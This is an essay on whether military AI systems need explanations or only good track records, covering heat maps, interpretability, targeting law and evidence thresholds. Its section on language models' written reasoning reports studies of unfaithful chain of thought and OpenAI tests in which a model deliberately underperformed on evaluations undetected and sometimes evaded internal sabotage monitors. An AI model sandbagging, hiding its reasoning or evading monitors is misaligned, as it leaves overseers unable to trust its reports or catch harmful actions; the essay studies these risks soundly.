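*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN institute, distinguishes predictability, the demand that an AI system do what people expect, from understandability, the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. People often merge the two. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. This definition covers incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones, so a detector that always fails in fog is predictable in that respect.

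People can understand a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. Each drone in a swarm of 200 might follow three rules written by a programmer: keep a minimum distance from its neighbours, match their direction and move towards the target. Anyone can read the rules, and an engineer with the flight log can explain any single turn afterwards. But the swarm's shape ten minutes from now depends on thousands of small interactions, and nobody can work it out from the rules alone. Humphreys describes the same feature in agent-based simulations, where many units follow their own rules and large-scale patterns appear only when somebody runs the program. Simulating the swarm beforehand would help if the simulated wind and enemy resemble the real ones.

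Wood (2024) argues the opposite in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, comparing advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles. The handler of an explosives dog may not know how the dog recognises a scent, but may know from experience that it becomes unreliable in great heat or after an hour's work. Wood concludes that explanations are valuable mainly to the people who design and repair a system, while its users need to know when it will and will not work.

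*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates why this knowledge can matter with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same expected performance, 62.5%. A simple formula based on how winding the road is can predict the performance of one of them well. In an extreme version of the example, one car would complete every trip on straight roads and none on winding ones, while another would fail at random. The first car's owner could prevent every failure by avoiding winding roads, but the second car's owner would have no such option.

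Opacity due to complexity therefore always deprives people of an explanation, but it doesn't always prevent them from foreseeing failures. Testing can show where a system fails within the conditions tested. Outside those conditions, an explanation may be the only warning. The detector that relies on mud to find tanks could pass every test on muddy ground, and only a commander who knew it relied on mud would expect failures elsewhere. Boothby raises the same worry when he asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons.

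Wood accepts that knowing why a system selects certain targets might help soldiers learn its limits faster. His view that predictability is enough is most convincing for the older weapons he discusses, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, because they follow clear targeting parameters. It is less convincing for learned systems because they can change more suddenly than animals do. A handler gets to know one dog over years, but a software update can replace a model overnight with one that fails in different places.

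Spazian and colleagues add that a system's predictability and understandability depend on the people using it and on the environment. In a statement from UNIDIR, Holland Michel went further and called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is a fair warning about unfamiliar conditions, but it is too pessimistic about familiar ones, where testers can estimate how often a system fails and sometimes when.

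### Readable models and heat maps

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped start the search for better explanations by funding a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Wood credits military researchers with leading the early work and says the field aims to make models easier to explain while keeping their performance high, and to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage them. The programme ended before today's language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the kinds of explanation it studied.

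When a model is simple enough to read, the model itself is the most faithful explanation of its answers. A conflict-forecasting program might contain the rule "if both states have mobilised their reserves and talks have stopped, rate the risk as high". The program uses this rule to compute its answer, so the rule cannot misrepresent how the program reached it. *From Black Box to Watchtower*, a United Nations University article, objects to forecasting tools that produce probabilities without explanations and calls for uncertainty to be "legible, contestable and governable".

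A readable rule may still be false, for example because it reflects a coincidence in a few past wars. Readable models also work best when the inputs mean something to people, as troop numbers do. Individual pixels mean little to people, and a list of 50,000 rules about them would be about as hard to follow as a neural network.

Feature attribution leaves the complex model unchanged and estimates afterwards how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One method is to cover parts of an image in turn and record how far the score falls. Suppose a detector gives the label "tank" a score of 92%. The score falls to 85% when the turret is covered and to 30% when the mud around the tracks is covered. This suggests that the detector relies mostly on the mud. However, part of the drop may occur because the covering patch is itself unusual input for the model. Other methods calculate how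 a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, then display the result as a heat map over the image.

A heat map can look sensible without reflecting what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heat map should change greatly. Maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same and apparently resembled the output of edge-tracing software. An operator who saw a tank's outline highlighted on such a map might take it as evidence that the system had recognised the tank, even though a network with random parameters would have produced much the same map.

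Methods that pass this test have met only a minimum standard. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that explanations of object detectors depend heavily on the model, the training data and the setting, and often degrade under distribution shift. The explanations may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where a commander has few test results to go by.

### A language model's written reasoning

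Many language models generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates this text in the same way as any other, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer. It can still look like an ideal explanation because it is in ordinary language that anyone can read.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would have included the hint. On average, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning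 in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An analyst whose question suggests the expected answer could therefore get that answer back, with plausible reasons that omit the question's influence.

Both models date from early 2025, and the questions did not require much written work. On a harder problem, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to reach the answer, and the text then has to contain more of the real computation.

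Safety teams can use a model's written reasoning even if it is incomplete. They look for monitorability, meaning that a person or program reading the reasoning can detect particular behaviour, such as attempted sabotage. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors described such oversight as valuable but "fragile".

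*OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The researchers told the models to control the form of their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters, and the models mostly failed. In March 2026 this seemed encouraging, because a model that cannot keep a word out of its reasoning would presumably also struggle to hide a plan there.

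Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra and calls the increase an improvement, although it makes oversight harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's fuller documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it across most lengths of output.

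OpenAI also ran tests in which it pushed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

These results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring, not what it tends to do. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging depended partly on the written reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does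 not establish reliability across settings.

Future designs may reduce monitorability further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers. In this design, a model can pass its intermediate numbers through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so more of the computation happens without text. The experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. An intelligence agency that checks a model through its written reasoning would have to retest monitorability with every new version.

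### Inspecting the model's internal activity

OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. One option is to examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers have found better estimates of a model's accuracy in its activations than in its written output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map, because the researchers tested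 their explanation by changing the computation and got the result it implied.

The same work found that the model's explanation of how it had added two numbers did not match its actual computation. When the model correctly added 36 and 59, the researchers traced one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it had reached 95, its output described the method taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9 and carries the 1.

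Their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take an expert hours to analyze. An engineer diagnosing a repeated failure or an investigator working after a strike can spend that time, but an operator with a target on the screen cannot. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A supplier that offers only a connection to its servers can keep those numbers secret, which prevents inspection even by engineers who have the tools and the time.

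## Whether a good track record can stand in for an explanation

When nobody can explain a system's outputs, its track record may be the main evidence in its favour. Some philosophers think a good record is enough to justify believing an output. Their critics think a decision that can kill people also needs reasons that someone can examine. Both sides have argued mostly about medicine and criminal justice, but many of their arguments also apply to weapons and intelligence.

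### The argument from opacity

The case against opaque systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes a high-stakes decision must be able to justify it to the people it affects.
2. Justification requires reasons that others can examine.
3. An opaque system offers no such reasons.
4. Therefore, nobody may use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions.

The first premise fits a court better than a battlefield. A defendant who is refused bail can ask why and appeal, but soldiers don't owe the enemy an explanation before they fire, and a person killed in a strike can't receive one. A weaker, more plausible version is that whoever makes the decision must be able to justify it to someone, such as a court or an investigator, who reviews it on behalf of the people affected.

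The second premise can be read in two ways. A commander might give as a reason that a detector was right in 980 of 1,000 tests under similar conditions. An investigator can examine that reason by checking the test records and how similar the conditions were. If such a record counts as a reason, the second premise is true but the third is false, because an opaque system can have a good record. On a stricter reading, the reasons must be about the particular target, such as "the vehicle has a turret". The third premise is then mostly true of neural networks, since the explanations that other software produces for them may not reflect how they reached their outputs. But the second premise would need a defence, because it presupposes that a good record is not enough, which is the point in dispute.

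The conclusion is also too broad, because the premises rule out, at most, decisions based on an opaque output alone. Suppose an opaque detector flags a lorry, an officer sends a drone to look, and the drone films soldiers loading rockets. The officer can use the film to justify a strike, regardless of why the detector flagged the lorry.

### Medicines, dosing software and dogs

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They justified both treatments with evidence that patients improved.

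Convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and deaths than the comparison group.

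Where theory is weak, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Nobody knows the causes of hostile behaviour that well, so an analyst's explanation of why three men look hostile may deserve less weight than a count of how often such judgments were right. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

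The comparison with medicines has limits because an enemy can adapt to a detector, whereas a headache does not adapt to aspirin. Bacteria do adapt to antibiotics, and doctors respond by monitoring whether the drugs still work, but an enemy may adapt within days.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. Their example is software that calculates chemotherapy doses. The evidence that it is reliable comes from four sources:

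- verification and validation, in which developers compare the software's answers with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core features of the model or a simplification that someone built into it
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgment of experts in the field.

Being right most of the time is a low standard for some decisions. A detector that is right 60% of the time meets it but falls far short of a 90% threshold for striking. An authority therefore has to decide separately how reliable a system must be.

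Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency can replace reliability. To make a skin-cancer classifier transparent, developers might add a second program that reports which features of a mole led to the diagnosis. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, and if it is as opaque as the first, the same problem arises again. This is a good objection to complicated explanation software, but not to a model simple enough to read, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that many of their critics worried about reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

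Their most useful concession is that a reliable system can justify a belief without justifying an action. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and put safety first, and still act differently. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the reliabilist case compelling, but still see reasons for fear.

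Wood applies a similar view to weapons when he compares AI systems to combat dogs. He adds that an animal's predictability depends on who is predicting. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do, but a handler is likely to be better at predicting their own dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, including one when it knows food is nearby and is trying to find it, and he doubts that a detailed description would enable a stranger to do the same. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality, then give systems to people with only general training.

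Wood cites the American warship Vincennes as an example of bad teamwork between people and machines. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, rather than to a lack of explanations. But he grants that the system was probably opaque to its users in practice, so we cannot tell from this case whether a clear explanation would have stopped the crew.

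The comparison with dogs assumes that people find out when a detection was wrong. A dog's handler usually learns whether there was a bomb, but an operator whose detector labels vehicles 30 kilometres away may never learn what was in them. The operator could use the system for years without learning its weaknesses.

### What reasons can reveal

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people often don't have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes errors more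 likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues that simple models are likely to do well when data are limited. Many different models then fit the data about equally well, and such a large collection probably includes one that people can read. Reading a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

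These examples mostly involve inputs that already mean something to people, such as a person's age. COMPAS is also opaque because its owner keeps it secret, so it is weak evidence about whether a neural network can be replaced. For images, Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of the training images, such as a typical head or throat. The networks compute their answers from these comparisons, and their accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. A military version might show that it had matched a patch of mud instead of a turret. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes task that needed a completely opaque model, though she accepts that some may exist. Summarising a hundred intercepted messages is a likely candidate, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can do it.

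Her argument about outside information also applies to military decisions. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and judges who do not know this cannot adjust for it properly. Suppose a system gives a convoy an 80% chance of being military, and an officer knows that it is market day, when civilian convoys are four times as common as usual. If the system did not account for market day, the officer should lower the estimate to 50%. If it did, the estimate should stay at 80%. An officer who cannot find out what the system accounted for cannot choose between the two figures.

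Knowing a system's reasons can also show that its track record is about to stop applying, as with the detector that relied on mud to find tanks. Rudin describes a real case in which a neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and referred to the type of X-ray machine. Such a network could perform well for years and then fail when the hospital bought new machines.

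People can sometimes tell that a track record has stopped applying without knowing the model's reasons, although some people claim that only reasons can reveal this. In another of Rudin's cases, Google displayed air-quality estimates during the 2018 California wildfires from BreezoMeter, a company whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities. Other models rated it dangerous, and people found ash on their cars, so they could tell that the estimate was wrong without knowing how the model worked. However, they could do so only after it had given bad advice, and a similar error in military use could lead to a strike on the wrong people.

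A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Someone who accepts a good track record in place of an explanation can reply that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care, a task on which nobody had tested it. That is correct, but a hospital might not notice the difference between the two tasks until someone saw how the model rated patients with asthma.

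### 95% overall, 60% in fog

People who hold either view need to know which record applies to the case at hand. Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 images of vehicles, half military and half civilian. It labels 950 correctly, and the testers then sort the images by weather.

| Conditions | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Fog | 100 | 60 | 60% |
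| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% figure is an average across both kinds of weather, so it depends on how many foggy images the testers happened to include. In a valley with fog half the time, the same detector would be right only about 79% of the time. If military and civilian vehicles are equally common there, and the detector is equally likely to mistake either for the other, its accuracy is also the chance that a "military" label is correct. A commander who requires a 90% chance would then strike in fog if relying on the overall record, but not if relying on the record in fog.

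If tonight is foggy, 60% is clearly the better guide. But it is also dark, the vehicles are lorries, and the drone is flying low. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem: any single case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the rates alone do not show which class to use. Choosing the narrowest class does not solve the problem, because that class contains only tonight's case and has no track record. Even a somewhat broader class may have too few cases for a precise estimate. If only 8 test images showed lorries in fog at night, and the detector labelled 5 of them correctly, its true accuracy in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 86%.

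A sensible compromise is to divide the record by the features that affect accuracy, keeping each group large enough to be informative. Choosing those features requires some understanding of how the detector fails, so even the reliability view depends on a modest explanation. People can sometimes find that explanation without examining the network. Anyone can guess that fog hides a vehicle's outline, and testers can check. But few people would think to sort X-rays by the word "portable" before learning that the network used it.

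The people who need the 60% figure may not have it. The testers know it only if they recorded the weather. The supplier may know it but advertise the 95%. An operator near the front can see the fog but may never have seen the test results, and a commander who has read them may be too far away to know about the fog. A handler of the kind Wood describes could learn from experience that the detector is less reliable in fog, since it mislabels one in every 90 clear images and two in every five foggy ones, but only if someone tells the handler which labels were wrong.

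If nobody recorded the weather, 95% may be the best figure the commander has, but it would still be badly wrong for tonight. Whether the commander is to blame depends on what a careful person would have asked. A careful person would ask about fog, so relying on 95% without asking would be negligent. It would be much harder to blame someone for missing a hidden cue like the word on the X-rays.

An AI system's reliability can also vary between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A good record at one hospital was therefore not enough to justify using it at the other.

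### The charge of a double standard

Critics of opaque AI may be asking more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human choices often depend on intuition and first impressions, and that people are frequently wrong about their own motives. The reasons people give afterwards are seldom longer than a few sentences, and others usually accept them. But some proposals for AI would require access to its inner workings. A British House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some fields, even if that made it less accurate.

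Experiments support their doubts about human reasons. In one, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people tolerate unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand those decisions.

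Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the charge of a double standard, which it breaks into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If judges and algorithms were equally bad at explaining bail decisions, defendants could reasonably want better explanations from both.

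The first premise is also doubtful, because investigators can question people. They can ask a sergeant what he saw, from how far away, and whether he considered that the men might be farmers. The sergeant may be wrong about his own motives, but investigators can check his claim that he saw a rifle against the video and other witnesses. A label and a score give them much less to check. A system that listed the evidence for its conclusion would give them more, even if nobody could trace its inner workings.

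Giving a reason can also influence what people do next. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires another with just as little will face criticism for inconsistency. In follow-up experiments with the faces, people tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. Giving reasons apparently made their later choices more predictable, even though those reasons did not explain their original choice. But predictable people can still be wrong, and a commander who has publicly defended a bad reason may find it harder to abandon.

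The prospect of punishment may also make people more careful, but it has no such effect on a detector. The people who build, approve and use the detector can still be held accountable for what they did. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although many could not fully explain how the machines work. People can therefore be accountable for using a system they can't explain, provided that someone had good evidence for using it in those conditions. Rudin warns that companies often profit from opaque models without being responsible for individual predictions, so they may have little incentive to collect that evidence.

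Even if people and machines were equally opaque, a higher standard for machines could sometimes be fair. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard in two kinds of situation. Scale is a separate reason in military use. If an enemy's decoy fools one sentry, other sentries may still recognise it, but a decoy that fools one copy of a detector will probably fool every copy in the army under similar conditions.

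### Where the two views agree

The two views disagree about justification but support many of the same rules. Both give an army reason to limit a detector to tasks and conditions in which it has performed well, and to tell operators its accuracy in fog as well as its overall accuracy. Both are also compatible with the claim that a reliable output does not settle whether to strike. Wood, who is the most sceptical about giving soldiers explanations, still wants engineers to have them.

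Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. This rule sacrifices no accuracy, so someone who cares only about reliability has little reason to object, although readable models can take more work to build. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. An army would then know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

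The views diverge when the opaque model is more accurate. Suppose it makes 3 errors per 100 images in testing and a readable model makes 7. In conditions like those of the tests, the readable model would make more than twice as many mistakes. In an unfamiliar region, the readable model could be more accurate, and the army would have a better chance of foreseeing where it would fail. The army can choose by results if it can test both models there first, but the case for the readable model is much stronger if it has to deploy before testing.

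## How certain an attacker must be before using lethal force

A commander who knows how accurate a detector is in tonight's fog must still decide whether that accuracy is high enough for a strike. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, restricts this decision. It permits attacks on fighters and military objects, forbids attacks directed at civilians, and sets rules for attackers who are unsure which they are facing.

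### The rules on doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, 177 states have ratified it, but the United States has not. Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Under Article 52(3), they must also presume, in case of doubt, that houses, schools and other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are not being used for military action. Article 52(3) does not cover lorries or other means of transport, so an attacker who is unsure about a lorry need not presume that it is civilian, but Article 50(1) still applies to the driver.

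The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules. Hardly any identification in war is free of doubt, so if the slightest doubt were enough, almost every attack would be unlawful. Some governments read the rules more loosely. Britain applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt", and Norway, in its military manual, weighs the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking. Nasu and Watts write that the delegates who drafted Article 50(1) deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. On their reading, the delegates wanted to stop soldiers from shooting on speculation, and did not intend anything like a burden of proof in court.

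Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. This duty is separate from the rule on doubt. Suppose a commander is 95% sure of a target and could become 99% sure by keeping a drone overhead for ten more minutes, at no risk to anyone. The commander has to wait, even if 95% would have been enough without a drone. The information used for verification also has to be current. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) attributes the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to data that was probably outdated.

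Courts judge an attacker by what a reasonable person would have believed in the same position, with the information available at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that a person may be attacked only when it is reasonable, in the circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. A reasonable mistake therefore does not break the rule, but a careless one can, even if it is honest. A commander who uses AI would presumably also be judged by what a careful user would have found out about the system, such as its accuracy in fog.

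### American law and American policy

The Pentagon took a different view in the first edition of its Law of War Manual, published in 2015. It denied that customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, contained any presumption of civilian status. It said such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), by the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, describes a new section on feasible ways to verify targets and stresses that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment.

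Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption is broader than the treaty's, because it applies even when nothing about the target has raised a doubt, and they worry that soldiers will hesitate. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, thinks the changes create confusion about implementation. Some of that confusion is easy to see with a probabilistic system, because the word "indicates" does not specify how much evidence is enough to overcome the presumption. One lawyer could argue that a score of 70% indicates a military target, and another that it indicates only a reason to look again.

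American strike policy has used stricter-sounding terms. President Obama's 2013 guidance for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Military targeting doctrine calls for "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. Neither term has an official percentage, and presidents can change such policies without changing the law.

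A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how little "reasonable certainty" can guarantee. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed about 180 people at the airport. American forces tracked a white Toyota for about eight hours, concluded that it was carrying explosives for another attack, and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie later told reporters that the strike had been a mistake, made under a standard of reasonable certainty. The forces had reason to fear that people would die if they waited, and the observations they had collected over those hours seemed to support one another.

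Such standards also depend on staff who can look for contrary evidence. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* that the US defence secretary gutted the programme meant to reduce civilian harm, against the advice of senior officers.

### Whether the law should set a number

The legal scholar Adil Haque argued in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) for a minimum standard of justification that military advantage cannot lower. Without one, if wrongly holding fire were 9 times worse than wrongly striking, the threshold formula explained earlier would allow a soldier to shoot at anyone with more than a 10% chance of being hostile, and most of the people shot could be civilians. A legal minimum of, say, 90% certainty would rule this out however high the stakes were.

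Stating the required certainty as a number would also help officers notice when they disagree. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to write that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two officers who both require "reasonable certainty" may disagree just as widely without noticing.

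Critics reply that one number cannot suit every attack. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty an attacker needs varies with the circumstances. Soldiers have little time to check when a crew seems about to fire a rocket into a town, but they may have much more when the target is a man asleep at home. Another problem is that soldiers cannot measure the probability that they are right. A sergeant who must be 90% sure before firing will probably report being 90% sure, and that report will be no more informative than "I was sure."

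Setting a numerical threshold in law could also weaken civilian protection. If the law required 90% certainty, armies might treat that as permission to be wrong about one target in ten, and stop looking for more evidence once they reached 90%. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken as armed forces substitute probabilistic outputs for the qualitative judgments that the law requires.

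These objections are convincing for a soldier aiming a rifle, but weaker for software. A system that flags targets above a cutoff already contains a number, and if lawyers and commanders do not choose it, an engineer will. In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby suggests that states may have to prescribe thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, so that testers have a standard to apply. An army could set such a threshold as a minimum for using a system at all and still require an officer to verify each target, so that meeting the threshold would not by itself authorize a strike.

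### The 990 gatecrashers

Both sides of that debate assume that a high enough probability would justify an attack, but they disagree about whether anyone can say how high it must be. A puzzle about evidence in court casts doubt on their shared assumption.

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 10 of them have paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, and has no other evidence. There is a 99% probability that he did not pay. Lawyers usually explain the civil standard of proof as a probability above 50%, so by that standard the organiser should win. Yet most people think it would be wrong to hold the man liable on the 99% figure alone. If it were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and win every case, including those against the 10 who had paid.

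The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the case in 1977, with less extreme numbers. Most people would accept a verdict against the man if a witness who is right 95% of the time testified to seeing him climb the fence. This makes the case more puzzling, because the organiser would win with evidence that seems weaker than the evidence that failed.

Judith Jarvis Thomson answers in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the evidence should have the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the witness is right that the man climbed the fence, the man's climbing it caused the testimony. The attendance figures have no such connection to what this particular man did.

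In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a test called sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the accusation had been false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence. But the figures would hardly have changed, since 989 of the 1,000 spectators would still not have paid. Enoch and colleagues think courts should care about this mainly because of incentives. If courts relied on the figures, buying a ticket would lower a spectator's apparent probability of guilt only from 99% to 98.9%, so he would have little reason to buy one.

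Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), tests evidence by asking whether an error would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light, a lookalike or a lie. No such explanation is needed if the randomly chosen man turns out to have paid, because everyone knew that 10 people had.

### From the court to the battlefield

If the court refuses to act on the figures, the organiser loses the price of a ticket, but an army that holds fire may lose lives. Suppose that ten lorries are driving towards a field hospital, and a reliable informant says that nine carry bombs and one carries flour. The guards cannot tell which lorry carries the flour and have no time to inspect them. Their evidence about each lorry is statistical, like the organiser's, and at 90% it is weaker. Many people would still allow the guards to destroy all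 ten. Far fewer would allow an army to kill 1,000 sleeping men because 990 of them are fighters, if it had time to find out which. So the objection to statistical evidence seems to weaken in an emergency, but it still applies when there is time to learn more.

The decision also has a different purpose. A court decides whether someone has done wrong, while an attacker may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong. The incentive argument fits targeting poorly, because armies do not strike to encourage people to buy tickets or obey rules. But a related argument still applies, because civilians need to be able to protect themselves by staying out of the fighting. If an army selects targets by neighbourhood or family, a man gains little safety by refusing to join an armed group.

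Replacing probability with individual evidence, instead of requiring both, could also lead to more mistaken strikes. An army that made 1,000 strikes on evidence like the witness's, at 95% probability, would hit 50 wrong targets. At 99%, even with evidence like the attendance figures, it would hit 10. The 40 additional victims would gain nothing from the better kind of evidence. In war, it is therefore more plausible to require sensitivity in addition to a high probability, and to let an emergency override the sensitivity requirement.

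Many outputs of probabilistic systems are more like a witness's testimony than like the attendance figures, even though the systems learned from statistics. When a detector labels a tank, its output normally depends on light reflected from that tank, and a lorry in the same place would probably have received a different label. But if the detector relies on mud, it would have given a muddy lorry the same label, so its output is not sensitive to whether the vehicle is a tank. A user who doesn't know what the detector relies on therefore can't tell which kind of evidence it provides.

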